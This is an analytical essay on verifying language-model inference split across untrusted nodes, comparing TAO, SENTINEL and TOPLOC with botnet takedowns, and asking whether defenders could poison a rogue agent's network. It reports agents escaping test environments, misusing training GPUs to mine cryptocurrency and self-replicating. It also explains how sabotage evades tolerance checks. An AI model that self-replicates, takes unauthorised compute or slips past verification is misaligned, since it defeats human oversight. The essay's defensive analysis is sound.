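Full proofs need no tolerance for rounding, but they take from about 40 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as generating the reply. Checks that need less computing compare ordinary floating-point results and have to accept small differences. They assume that a difference this small does no harm and that a failed check identifies the node responsible. Both assumptions are doubtful in a chain, because each node works on numbers that earlier nodes produced.

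### Choosing a tolerance

Suppose rounding makes honest results differ by amounts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001. A tolerance of 0.003 would wrongly flag 0.27% of honest results. But a 500-token reply from a 22-node chain involves 11,000 stage outputs. If a checker compared just one number from each, a reply computed entirely by honest nodes would set off about 30 false alarms.

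To limit false alarms to one reply in a hundred, the checker would have to raise the tolerance to about 0.005. A saboteur could then shift a result by several times the typical honest difference and usually pass. In practice, rounding differences are occasionally large, so the tolerance may have to be even higher.

Averaging many results, as Token-DiFR does, reduces random differences and allows a tighter error limit, but it dilutes a change that affects only one word. A false alarm does more damage when it names a node, because the node may lose its pay or its place in the network.

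### Why an error can surface at another node

In a chain of four nodes, A to D, with a tolerance of 0.01, B might add an error of 0.004 to its output. C's layers might then triple the error to 0.012, and D's layers might triple it again to 0.036. A checker that compares each node's output with its own run from the prompt would pass B and flag C, even though C did its work correctly.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors in networks that train split models can grow until they cross a threshold several stages later, so a check may flag an honest node and miss the attacker.

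Ordinary rounding errors don't seem to build up in this way. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared three models across four types of GPU. The average differences were typically between 0.000001 and 0.00001, and stayed roughly level from the first operation to the last, apart from isolated spikes. But an honest node's rounding errors fall in no particular direction and partly cancel out, while a saboteur can choose its errors, so this result doesn't settle what a saboteur can do.

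### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

TAO, Yao and colleagues' system, accepts a reply unless someone challenges it within a set period. A challenger reruns the request and, if the new results differ too much from the original ones, starts a dispute that narrows the disagreement to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication.

Suppose a model has eight operations and the node falsified the sixth:

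1. The node splits the model into operations 1–4 and 5–8 and publishes hashes of each part's inputs and outputs. The challenger accepts the first part and disputes the second.
2. The node splits the second part into 5–6 and 7–8. The challenger disputes 5–6, the earliest part with a discrepancy.
3. The node splits that part into 5 and 6. The challenger accepts 5 and disputes 6.

The two sides now agree on the inputs to operation 6, so anyone can rerun it and see who is right. Choosing the earliest discrepancy matters because the false result also affects everything after it. When the model generates text token by token, the two sides would first find the earliest disputed token and then search within the step that produced it.

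The models that Yao and colleagues tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operations. Splitting them in half each time took 11 to 13 rounds. Splitting BERT-large, an older language model, into 12 parts each time took only about three rounds.

TAO assumes that one node runs the whole model. When a model is split across nodes, each operation belongs to one stage, so finding the false operation would also identify the node responsible, provided the nodes had committed to what they sent one another.

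### Theoretical and measured limits

TAO has two ways to judge the final operation. One is a theoretical limit on rounding error. When a machine adds *n* numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the worst possible error is about

(*n* − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of their absolute values)

For 14,336 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is about 0.085, which allows for every rounding error pushing the sum in the same direction. A tighter version assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero, and replaces *n* − 1 with 4√(*n* − 1). This limit is about 0.003 and should hold at least 99.93% of the time.

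The other limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and compared every operation's results between GPUs. They recorded the whole spread of differences, so a node can't make every number as wrong as the worst one from an honest node. They tripled the recorded differences as a safety margin. For the two language models, typical measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

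A node automatically loses the dispute if its result is outside the theoretical limit. If the result is inside, a committee of other nodes reruns the operation and votes on whether the result meets the measured limit. Each member does little work, but the verdict depends on most of the committee being honest. New hardware or software can also round differently enough to break a measured limit, so the network would have to repeat the measurements before accepting the new hardware or software.

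### How well TAO resists sabotage

Yao and colleagues tested TAO against an attacker that knew the limits and tried to make the model choose a particular wrong answer. On Qwen3-8B, the attacker failed in all 1,250 attempts under the measured limits. It succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts under the worst-case limits, and in up to 2.4% under the tighter theoretical limits, depending on how unlikely the target token was. On BERT-large, it succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts under the worst-case limits.

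The measured limits also caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

The attack tests were probably easier to pass than real sabotage would be. For each text, Yao and colleagues ranked the possible tokens by how far they scored below the model's choice, then picked one target at random from each fifth of the ranking. Their figures imply that even in the closest fifth, the average gap was about 18 points. The attacks reduced that gap by an average of 0.77 points, or 4%. That is far too little to make the model choose an absurd token, but it could be enough to swap two plausible words, which may be only half a point apart, like "on" and "down" in the earlier example.

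Yao and colleagues acknowledge that tolerated differences can change which token is chosen when scores are close. They suggest a fixed rule for near-ties, such as always taking the alphabetically first token, so that honest nodes would usually agree. But the rule needs a cut-off for what counts as a near-tie, and a saboteur might be able to push a pair of scores across it.

The tests also used 32-bit arithmetic, while many language models run in 16-bit formats. Half precision has a rounding step about 8,000 times larger, so measured limits for an ordinary 16-bit service would probably be much looser.

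If every operation stays within its limit but the errors add up to a wrong reply, the challenger can see that the reply is wrong but has no false operation to identify. The committee will accept whichever operation the challenger picks, so under TAO's rules the challenger loses the dispute and part of its deposit. Yao and colleagues found no sign that tolerated errors build up this far, but their evidence is the same set of attack tests.

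When nobody disputes a result, the settings TAO needs add little computation, and they increased Qwen3-8B's running time by 0.3%. In a dispute, the challenger had to do between about half and all of the computation in one pass through the model. But someone has to rerun a request to know whether to challenge it. The network pays successful challengers out of the penalties and adds random audits funded by users. TAO's payment analysis assumes that a carefully targeted attack costs the node far more than it earns, which gives a lazy node, but not a saboteur, a reason to avoid one.

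### Watching the traffic between stages

SENTINEL doesn't recompute anything. It puts trusted verifier nodes between the stages of a model in training, and all traffic passes through them. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations it sees and flags a node whose output lies unusually far from that average. For example, if the average for one number is 2.0 and the latest outputs average 3.0, the new value is

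0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.1

so a sudden change has little immediate effect on the standard of comparison. The verifiers also watch gradients, the signals that travel backwards through the model during training and show how to adjust its parameters. They measure distance from the average in four ways and adjust the thresholds to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

SENTINEL has two safeguards against blaming the wrong node. When a verifier flags a node, it notifies the verifiers further along, and they attribute any later anomalies in the same batch of data to that node. SENTINEL also normally bans a node only after five violations, and it cancels a violation after 100 clean steps. It bans a node immediately for a deviation more than 100 times the threshold.

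In the main experiment, 128 nodes trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters. At each stage, two of the eight nodes were malicious, though only a quarter of the attackers were active at any time. In nine of the 12 tests in which attackers altered activations, SENTINEL identified every attacker and banned no honest nodes. It was less reliable in the other three, and in some of the larger experiments.

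| Setting | Attack on activations | Malicious nodes banned | Banned nodes that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model, 128 nodes, 25% malicious | Random values | 100% | 100% |
| Same | Outputs from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 88.9% |
| Same | Added noise | 91.7% | 84.6% |
| 0.6B model, 256 nodes, 37.5% malicious | Added noise | 25.6% | 100% |
| 1.2B model, 64 nodes, 37.5% malicious | Outputs from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 37.5% |
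| Same | Added noise | 0% | 0% |

In the fifth row, five of every eight nodes that SENTINEL banned were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues say they did little tuning for the larger experiments and accept that the false alarms need work. In the main experiment, SENTINEL also missed every attacker in four of the 12 tests on gradients. In all four, the attackers reversed the signs of some or all of the numbers.

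The missed attacks did limited damage. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 3.82 without an attack and between 3.89 and 3.99 after the missed gradient attacks. With no verification, sending zeros instead of activations raised the loss to 11.76. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that attackers who stay below the threshold can move the trained model away from a good solution only by an amount proportional to that threshold.

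This standard is reasonable for training, but it is much less useful to someone who depends on a single reply. A running average describes what activations usually look like, not what they should be for a particular prompt, so an activation that turns a correct dose into a wrong one may look normal.

The method also needs trusted machines between the stages. In Petals, the client could take this role without holding the layers, since every stage's output passes through it. But it would see only its own traffic, and it would need a reliable sample to start from. SENTINEL's verifiers learned their averages during 1,000 steps in which every node behaved honestly.

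SENTINEL also requires more than half the nodes at each stage to be honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers a network can contain and still meet this requirement when nodes are assigned to stages at random. With 16 stages of 100 nodes each, the requirement is met with 95% probability for up to about 528 attackers, or 33% of the network. With eight nodes per stage, as in the main experiment, the formula gives no guarantee, because a few unlucky assignments could give attackers a majority at some stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues avoided this by placing exactly two attackers at every stage.

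### Replaying a failed reply stage by stage

TOPLOC v2, the split-model version of Prime Intellect's fingerprinting scheme, identifies a faulty node only after a reply fails its final check. Prime Intellect treats a correct final result as evidence that every stage was honest, so most replies need only one check. If that check fails, the checker replays the stages in order, finds the first faulty node and takes away its reward.

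The system has worked at scale. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs generated four million samples. Checking a sample typically took a twenty-fifth of the computing needed to generate it. TOPLOC v2 imposed 37 penalties, which the company reports as a false positive rate of 0.000925%.

That percentage is 37 divided by four million, so it seems to count every penalty as a mistake. If so, the run shows that false accusations were very rare per sample, but not how often the system correctly named a cheating node or how many cheats it missed. Even 37 mistakes could matter to the people affected, because if each had hit a different GPU, about 3% of the project's GPUs would have lost a reward they had earned.

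A saboteur also avoids the replay if its change stays within the tolerance of the final check. If there is a replay, the checker may still identify the wrong node, depending on what it feeds into each stage. If it uses its own results from the previous stage, it may attribute B's error to C, as in the four-node example. It will clear C if it uses the input C actually received. Prime Intellect doesn't specify in its announcements which input its checker uses.

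### Why correct steps can lead to a wrong result

*A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that keeping every layer's error within a small tolerance does not guarantee a roughly correct final output.

The checks in Zamir's model are local. The checker takes the output that the node reported for one layer, applies the next layer to it, and accepts the node's reported output for that next layer if no number in it differs from the checker's result by more than the tolerance *δ*. Zamir shows that anyone can rebuild a network so that it gives exactly the same answers as before but lets a node that passes all these checks steer the output to any value within a given range.

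The rebuilt network carries spare numbers alongside the ordinary activations. Each layer doubles them, and the last layer multiplies them by a fixed weight and adds the result to the output. In an honest run the spare numbers are all zero and doubling keeps them at zero, so they have no effect.

In Zamir's example, the tolerance is 0.001 and the network has 20 layers. A dishonest node sets one spare number to 0.001 after the first layer, which is just within the tolerance, and does everything else correctly. The number then doubles 18 times:

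0.001 × 2¹⁸ = 262

The last layer multiplies this by about 0.15, so the output moves by 40. If scores range from −20 to 20, a shift of 40 is enough to turn the lowest score into the highest. None of the weights is unusually large, and the only error in the run is 0.001.

With a tolerance of zero, this can't happen, because each layer then has only one acceptable output. Wang relies on that property in NanoZK and proves that if each layer's proof is exact and the commitments between layers hold, the proofs together determine the whole computation.

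Zamir's result assumes that an attacker built the network. A node in Petals can't add spare numbers to BLOOM, and a client or checker with the published weights would notice if someone had added them. The proof also covers only a simple type of network, without the attention or rescaling steps of a language model. It shows that layer checks that tolerate small errors can't guarantee a correct result in general, but it doesn't show that a saboteur could steer an ordinary model this easily.

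Zamir argues that checkers shouldn't assume a model is safe, since its supplier may have designed it to pass audits. Benchmark questions would not distinguish the rebuilt model from the original, because their honest answers are identical. This is a serious concern for networks that let anyone upload a model, but less so for those that serve well-known models.

TAO's theoretical limit would probably catch this trick. An honest machine gets each spare number by adding zeros, which involves no rounding, so the limit there is zero and even an error of 0.001 exceeds it. But this isn't a general guarantee. Lim and Yong point out that TAO has no theorem showing that separate tolerances across a language model add up to a correct result.

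Small tolerated errors can do more harm in language models than TAO's tests suggest. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (2026) reports that sabotage no larger than honest hardware variation substantially reduced task performance across several model families. It also reports that existing activation checks often accepted the false results or rejected them without identifying the responsible node. A tolerance based on honest variation therefore does not reliably limit harm, even when nobody has tampered with the model's design.

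### Checking each node on the input it received

One fix is to judge each node only on what it did with the numbers it received. In the four-node example, the checker would run C's layers on B's false output, get the same answer as C, and clear C. TAO does this for the last operation in a dispute. TensorCommitments (Baser et al.) also does it, by having the client recompute a number from the inputs that the node committed to.

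Naming the guilty node requires a reliable record of what passed between the nodes. If B claims to have sent one activation and C claims to have received another, the checker can't tell who is lying. Both nodes could sign a hash of each transmission, or the client could keep the record itself, as it already does during a Petals session. Baser and colleagues note, however, that a commitment such as a signed hash doesn't prove that the numbers came from the right computation.

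The record also has to cover the whole session. A stage's output for one token depends on the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so a checker can't verify the output for the 400th token without the node's inputs for the previous 399.

For BLOOM, one token's activation takes about 28.7 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. A session of 2,048 tokens on a 22-node chain therefore produces about 1.3 gigabytes of activations, or half that with Petals' 8-bit compression. A home computer can hold this for one conversation, but keeping such records for later disputes soon becomes expensive. A node that handled 200 requests a day, each with 500 tokens in total, would need 40 gigabytes to keep a week of its inputs and outputs, or 4 terabytes at 20,000 requests a day.

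Fingerprints take far less space, but they can only replace the stored outputs. The checker can't run a stage on a fingerprint, so someone still has to keep the full inputs.

Random audits would save more storage. If the network announces soon after each reply whether it will audit that job, the node can delete the records of jobs that won't be audited. At an audit rate of 1 in 630, the 40 gigabytes would shrink to about 64 megabytes. But if a user discovered a false reply days later, the evidence would probably be gone. The network would also have to penalise nodes that couldn't produce their records for an audit, or a saboteur could claim to have lost them. Some honest nodes with failed disks would therefore lose money.

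Checking nodes on their actual inputs avoids falsely accusing C, but it doesn't catch B, whose error of 0.004 is below the tolerance of 0.01. Taking more samples wouldn't help, because a sample exposes a node only if the sampled number is off by more than the tolerance, and none of B's numbers are.

Adding a check on the final result would at least protect the client. If D's output was off by 0.036, the client could reject the reply and try a different chain. But it would have no grounds for punishing any node, because every node had passed its own check.

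A network could look for nodes that appear unusually often in rejected chains over many requests. If B sabotaged half its jobs, at least half of its chains would fail, while an honest node that worked with many different partners would have a much lower failure rate. But a saboteur could act only once, or attack only when the chain includes a particular honest node, so that the failures count against that node as well. If the saboteur's error also stayed within the final check's tolerance, the client would have no failure to investigate.

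## What happened when defenders joined hostile peer-to-peer networks

Companies, researchers and police have acted as bad nodes themselves, joining networks they considered harmful and feeding them false data. They did this to music-sharing services in the early 2000s and later to several botnets, which are groups of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. All these networks were peer-to-peer, meaning that members (peers) exchanged data directly instead of through a central server that someone could seize.

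### False songs on KaZaA

In 2004, KaZaA was the most popular file-sharing program, with more than three million active users on a typical day. Record companies paid firms such as Overpeer to fill it with damaged copies of new songs. A typical decoy had the right title but tens of seconds of white noise in the middle. KaZaA didn't check what people shared, and anyone who downloaded a decoy into a shared folder began offering it to others.

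Liang, Kumar and colleagues, in *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, measured how widespread this pollution was. KaZaA's more powerful machines served as hubs, each with an index of the files on about 115 other computers. Liang and colleagues used ten computers to connect to hubs, search for chosen songs and collect the addresses of more hubs. They could reach most of the 20,000 to 30,000 hubs within an hour. They counted a version of a song as polluted if it wouldn't play or if its length differed from the CD's by more than 10%. For two songs, they listened to all 651 versions that had passed this test and found that 7% to 8% were bad, so their figures for pollution are slightly too low.

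The share of polluted copies on KaZaA ranged from 19.0% to 76.8% for seven recent hits, and exceeded half for four of them. Someone choosing copies at random would have needed 4.3 downloads on average to get a clean copy of the worst-affected song, D12's "My Band". This made KaZaA tiresome to use, but people willing to try again could still get the music.

The pollution seems to have been deliberate, because it was below 2% for three of five older hits. Liang and colleagues also tracked two songs for 19 days and found that the polluted share barely changed, so users weren't removing decoys faster than new ones arrived.

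KaZaA let users rate files, but fewer than 2% of copies had a rating. About half of the "My Band" copies with a good rating were polluted, and Liang and colleagues concluded that the pollution companies were rating their own decoys. For Britney Spears's "Toxic", however, 52% of all copies were polluted, but only 2% of copies with a good rating were. Liang and colleagues called the rating system meaningless, which seems too harsh, since ratings could help where they existed.

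Some users posted the hashes of good files on websites and message boards. But copying the same CD with different settings produced files with different hashes, and the song "My Band" alone had 49,447 versions. In BitTorrent, another file-sharing system, whoever publishes a file supplies a hash for each piece, and downloaders discard pieces that don't match. This stops strangers from corrupting a file on its way to the user, but anyone can still publish a decoy under a false name. In *Winnowing*, Shin, Reeves and colleagues (2009) still described pollution as a problem in many file-sharing systems, and proposed that peers cooperate to filter false entries out of search indexes.

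### Storm's mailboxes

Storm, a botnet that spread by email from late 2006, sent spam and flooded websites with traffic. Its operators sent it instructions through Overnet, an existing file-sharing network. Every Overnet peer had a random 128-bit ID, and every stored item had a key of the same length. To find an item, a peer contacted other peers whose IDs were progressively closer to the key. The distance between two numbers had a 1 wherever their binary digits differed and a 0 elsewhere, so the distance between 1011 and 0111 was 1100.

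Each computer infected by Storm, or bot, combined the date with a random number from 0 to 31 to get one of 32 keys for that day. It then searched Overnet for the key and found information that led it to a control machine.

Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008), in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, ran a bot on a monitored computer, recorded the key it searched for, reset the computer and repeated this until they had all 32 keys. They could also get the keys for future days by setting the computer's clock forward.

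Overnet accepted anyone who followed its protocol, so Holz and colleagues could add about 16.8 million Sybil identities. When a real peer searched for a key through one of these, it was sent to other false identities that seemed closer to the key, until the search ended at the researchers' own machine. The researchers could then see what peers were publishing and searching for. They could confirm 5,000 to 6,000 bots a day in Overnet, though there may have been many more. Storm later moved to a separate network that encrypted its messages, but the researchers could enter that one too because it still didn't authenticate peers. In January 2008, the new network usually had 15,000 to 30,000 bots online at a time.

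Holz and colleagues then tried to disrupt Storm in two ways. The first was an eclipse attack, in which they surrounded a key with false identities so that every search for it would end at one of them. This failed because Overnet stored copies across the whole range of IDs, not only near the key.

The second was to pollute the key with false entries. About every five seconds, they sent entries to about 2,200 peers near the key, and about 400 accepted them. Those 400 were enough because a normal search stops once it has plenty of results, and it found the false entries before reaching real ones further away. Within minutes, Storm's entries had almost disappeared from search results.

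They came back when the attack stopped. Even during the attack, a search that asked every peer in the network could find them, so Storm's operators could have countered the attack by changing how their bots searched. Holz and colleagues concluded that polluting every Storm key would disrupt the botnet's communication, but they reported measurements for only one key. Different versions of Storm were using about 1,000 keys a day. One machine, taking five seconds per key, would need 83 minutes to get through them all, so disrupting the whole botnet would probably have taken many machines working continuously.

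### Why some botnets were harder to infiltrate

Five years later, in *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues tested attacks on the peer-to-peer botnets then active. By then, all of the botnets' operators were signing their commands cryptographically, so defenders could join the networks but couldn't forge an order telling the bots to uninstall themselves.

They could, however, falsify the bots' lists of peers. Every bot keeps the addresses of some other bots and regularly exchanges addresses with them. The operators' signatures didn't cover these lists, and Rossow and colleagues, like Douceur, saw no secure way to authenticate peers without a central authority. In an attack called sinkholing, defenders do three things:

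1. They get the addresses of their own machines (sinkholes) onto as many bots' lists as possible.
2. They replace or spoil the other addresses, so that each bot can reach only sinkholes.
3. They block any backup channel that the bots could use to find one another again.

Rossow and colleagues built and tested prototypes of these attacks on real botnets, without attempting a full takedown. The table shows their results for the four families still active.

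| Botnet | Addresses that a false one can replace | Backup channel | Difficulty of sinkholing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Older ones, all at once | A domain name leading to infected machines | Relatively easy |
| ZeroAccess | Older ones, at least 16 at a time | None | Feasible with continued effort |
| Sality | Those with a low reputation, one per sinkhole address | None | Very hard |
| Zeus | Any, ten at a time | 1,000 new domain names a week | Hard, and temporary unless defenders block the domains |

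Sality's bots raised a peer's reputation when it answered correctly and lowered it when it didn't. The researchers' machines earned high reputations by following the rules, and bots then recommended them to other bots. But the researchers couldn't displace real peers that also had high reputations. They found a flaw that let them corrupt those peers' entries by changing the port number (the part of an address that directs traffic to a particular program), though this attack worked only on bots that accept incoming connections.

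Most bots don't accept incoming connections, because they are behind home routers or firewalls. Over 24 hours, a program that contacted bots in one Sality botnet found 22,351 internet addresses, while a machine that had joined the botnet and waited for bots to contact it recorded 912,090. Defenders therefore have to stay in such a network long enough for their machines' addresses to spread among the bots. Rossow and colleagues put their machines in place three weeks before taking measurements.

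Zeus's developers added a blacklist that blocked any internet address that sent too many requests. This slowed the attack because the defenders had to limit how fast each of their machines sent requests.

A botnet that is easy to disrupt may still last a long time. Researchers sinkholed the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, but the operators then built a third that used essentially the same protocol. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived families despite having no built-in backup channel. Its survival may have depended more on how much effort defenders had put into disrupting it than on the strength of its design.

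### The GameOver Zeus takedown

GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, stole banking passwords, and the FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses. Peterson (2014), in *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson*, told a Pennsylvania court that it had infected 500,000 to a million computers, with about 250,000 active at any time. The operators could update nearly all of the network within 24 hours, and had often done so after researchers attacked it or published its weaknesses, so an attack on one part would have given them time to repair the rest.

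The FBI therefore planned to cut three channels at the same time: the links between ordinary bots, the few thousand bots that relayed commands and stolen data, and the backup domains. The government blacked out its methods for the first two in the public version of the declaration, but Peterson described the method for the third in detail.

At least once a week, each bot computed a list of 1,000 domain names, started at a random point and tried them in order until one returned new peer addresses. It also ran the same search whenever it knew fewer than 25 peers, so emptying a bot's peer list could trigger this backup channel. Defenders had to control or block all 1,000 names every week, because the operators might need to register only one to start recovering bots.

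Researchers had worked out the algorithm that generated the domain names, so the FBI could predict them. The government asked the court to make the US-based registries redirect the names to a substitute server, and to make the largest American internet providers block the names ending in Russia's country code. This seems to have left a gap, because about three-quarters of the infected computers were outside the United States and might still have reached the Russian names. Either partners abroad closed the gap or the operators didn't exploit it in time.

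The court granted a restraining order on 28 May 2014, and the takeover began two days later. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, police from more than ten countries took part, and the security companies Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike provided technical help. Rossow's study had co-authors from both companies. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, supplied infrastructure and collected data on infected computers so that others could notify the owners.

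The Department of Justice later reported that all or nearly all active bots were communicating only with the substitute server, and that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31%. The takedown cut the bots off from their operators but left them infected. The number fell because owners and internet providers removed the malware.

Krebs on Security (2014) reported that the researchers involved were surprised when the operators made no visible attempt to retake the network. On 10 July, about five weeks after the takedown, spam began spreading a new version of the malware. Security researchers found, in an account published by Sophos, that this version had replaced peer-to-peer links with central servers, which bots located through a new list of domains. The defenders still controlled the old network. Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* describes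 the new botnet as growing steadily, though researchers took over some of its domains and estimated its size.

The malware came back without its peer-to-peer network. Brett Stone-Gross of Dell SecureWorks, one of Rossow's co-authors, had told eWEEK (*Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*) that there was "nothing stopping them from recreating the botnet from scratch". Keeping control of the old network also took continuing work, because its bots would generate 52,000 domain names a year. The court was still renewing its orders in November 2014, when it issued the *Second Amended Preliminary Injunction*.

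Open entry and weak checks on peers let defenders into KaZaA, Storm and GameOver Zeus, but only the GameOver Zeus operation cut off nearly the whole network. It differed mainly in scale and timing. The defenders attacked the peer links and the backup channel at the same time, gave the operators no warning, and had the legal power to keep both closed. The pollution of Storm was an experiment that lasted only as long as the researchers kept sending false entries.

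### Authority over other people's computers

The computers in a botnet belong to people who usually don't know their machines are infected. In the United States, the government's main legal tools against GameOver Zeus were sections 1345 and 2521 of Title 18, which let it ask a court to stop continuing fraud and illegal interception of communications. A federal court rule also allows a temporary order without notice to the other side. The government needed this secrecy because the operators could have moved their servers or changed the bots' protocol if warned.

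The orders gave the FBI only limited powers over victims. It could record the internet addresses of computers that contacted the substitute servers and share those addresses with computer emergency teams and companies that would help the owners remove the malware. The Department of Justice said that law enforcement never read the contents of victims' computers or communications.

The approach used against GameOver Zeus had a precedent in April 2011, when a Connecticut court issued a restraining order against the operators of another botnet, Coreflood. The Department of Justice (2017) cited the same two statutes when it asked a court in Alaska to act against Kelihos, which was still operating five years after researchers sinkholed its second version.

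An American court can give orders to American registries and internet providers, but not to those in other countries. In a linked operation against Cryptolocker, a program that encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom, the FBI relied on foreign police to seize servers in Canada, Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

A court-approved takedown can still harm victims. Peterson acknowledged that cutting off Cryptolocker would stop some people from paying the ransom and recovering their files. He expected this to affect only a small number of recent victims, because the program gave people just 72 hours to pay.

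Researchers also disagree about whether to contact infected computers. Rossow and colleagues note that some people may consider it unethical, while supporters argue that sinkholing does no further harm because the computers are already exchanging messages with other bots. That argument is stronger for a machine that waits for bots to contact it than for one that rewrites the peer lists on victims' computers.

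### Files, commands and computations

Unlike these networks, which carried files and commands, a network serving a language model carries computations that someone can repeat to check for false activations. KaZaA users had no such check for Overpeer's decoys because they had no reference copy of a song to compare with a download.

False activations also spread less easily than decoy songs did. Users copied decoy songs by sharing them, but a false activation affects only the session in which a node sends it, unless someone reuses the resulting text.

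The comparison is closer for how nodes find one another. A bot could check the signature on a command, but it couldn't verify a list of peers by recomputing it. It could only test whether the addresses answered, which defenders' sinkholes were built to do. A Petals client likewise has to trust what nodes announce about themselves. Rechecking results could expose a node that computes falsely, but it wouldn't help a client whose list contained only the attacker's machines and that had no other way to find honest ones.

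## Whether defenders could poison a rogue agent's network

If a rogue agent split its own model across scattered machines, it would have to pass activations through them for every word it generated. Defenders who controlled one of those machines could alter the computation behind the agent's decisions. Signing messages, as botnet operators could do with their commands, would not prevent this, because a signature verifies who sent a message, not whether the numbers in it are right.

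The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) uses "rogue AI" for a system that operates outside human control and in ways its developers and users didn't intend. The term includes an agent misbehaving on its developer's servers, where the developer can stop it. Poisoning matters only once an agent has left those servers and depends on at least one machine that defenders control.

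### No known case so far

Nobody has publicly reported an agent serving its own model from scattered machines. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents have already broken out of test environments and into other systems, but that full escape is still hypothetical. His main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Those agents ran on OpenAI's servers, so the attack doesn't show how an agent would cope with hardware it couldn't trust. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technology, says such an agent might next move to other hardware.

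One agent did take computing power without permission. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, researchers linked to Alibaba found that their agent, ROME, had used GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the activity. ROME did not use the GPUs to run copies of itself.

In laboratory tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents broke into computers and started a working copy of a model on each. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, using the weights of Qwen, an openly published model. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of attempts on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes one run in which copies spread through Canada, the United States, Finland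 and India. But the researchers had told the models to replicate and given them deliberately weak targets, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes. Each copy also ran on one machine, so no activations passed between machines for a defender to alter.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes another such test. The agent found vulnerabilities about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time and replicated 88% of the time. These rates multiply to 37% for the whole sequence. Anthropic's tests in October 2026 used cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete them all, while stronger models succeeded in simplified tests. Anthropic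 said that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

No published study seems to have tested poisoning against an agent of this kind. Vermeer considers scenarios in which a rogue AI copies itself across the internet and coordinates the copies, citing a 2024 threat model by METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do. He finds serious problems with three possible responses: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or use up its computing power. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses, for example, might take about 150 detonations. The tools that use up computing power, which he calls "digital vermin", are the closest to poisoning, but they would have to spread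 by themselves and might escape control too. A poisoned node, by contrast, could stay on one machine that its owner can switch off.

The case for poisoning therefore rests on studies of ordinary split models and on arithmetic.

### Why a shortage of hardware would help defenders

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. An agent with only 24-gigabyte gaming cards would need at least 21 of them in a chain, not counting the memory for stored keys and values. It would also have to accept most of the cards it could find, with little chance to inspect them.

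When chains are long, a small share of bad nodes can affect many of them. If defenders ran 2% of the nodes and the agent chose its chains at random, 35% of 21-node chains would include at least one defender node. *The Blind Spots of Detection* suggests that one may be enough. In its tests, altering the activations at a single node, once, during prefill, damaged the model's performance wherever the node was in the chain.

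An agent also makes many calls (requests and their replies) to its model for one task. If defenders spoiled 10% of calls, a 50-call task would have a 0.5% chance of having no spoiled calls. This overstates the damage, because some spoiled calls would change nothing important and an agent can often notice a failed step and repeat it. But repeating steps takes computing power, which this agent lacks.

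Checking the nodes' work also requires a computer the agent trusts. Fingerprint checks normally require running the whole model quickly on one trusted machine, and an agent that could do that wouldn't need the network. Loading a few layers at a time would avoid this requirement, but it would still take 500 gigabytes of memory on a trusted computer.

### Reading the agent's work

A defender's node could spy on the agent instead of sabotaging it. Qu and colleagues tested how much of a prompt a node can reconstruct from activations. Their method needs the weights of the layers before the node, which anyone can download if the model is openly published.

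The method starts with made-up input rows and adjusts them over 2,000 rounds until the earlier layers turn them into something close to the activation the node received. A penalty keeps each row near the real rows in the model's token table. The method then chooses the tokens one at a time, trying up to 20 candidates for each position. Ten are close to the adjusted row, and ten are tokens to which a smaller language model assigns high probability. It keeps the candidate whose activation best matches the one the node received.

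With Llama-65B split among four nodes, the last node recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. The second node, which had to work back through only 20 layers instead of 60, recovered 92.0%. When the model had some extra fine-tuned weights that the node couldn't see, the method still recovered 85.4% of tokens in one test.

Simple defences failed. When every node added strong random noise to its activations, the last node still recovered 79.5% of the tokens, and the model's output became much worse. Compressing activations to 8 bits barely helped, and compressing them to 4 bits hid more of the prompt but badly damaged the text. Encryption that allows computation on encrypted data would hide the prompt, but Qu and colleagues consider it far too slow.

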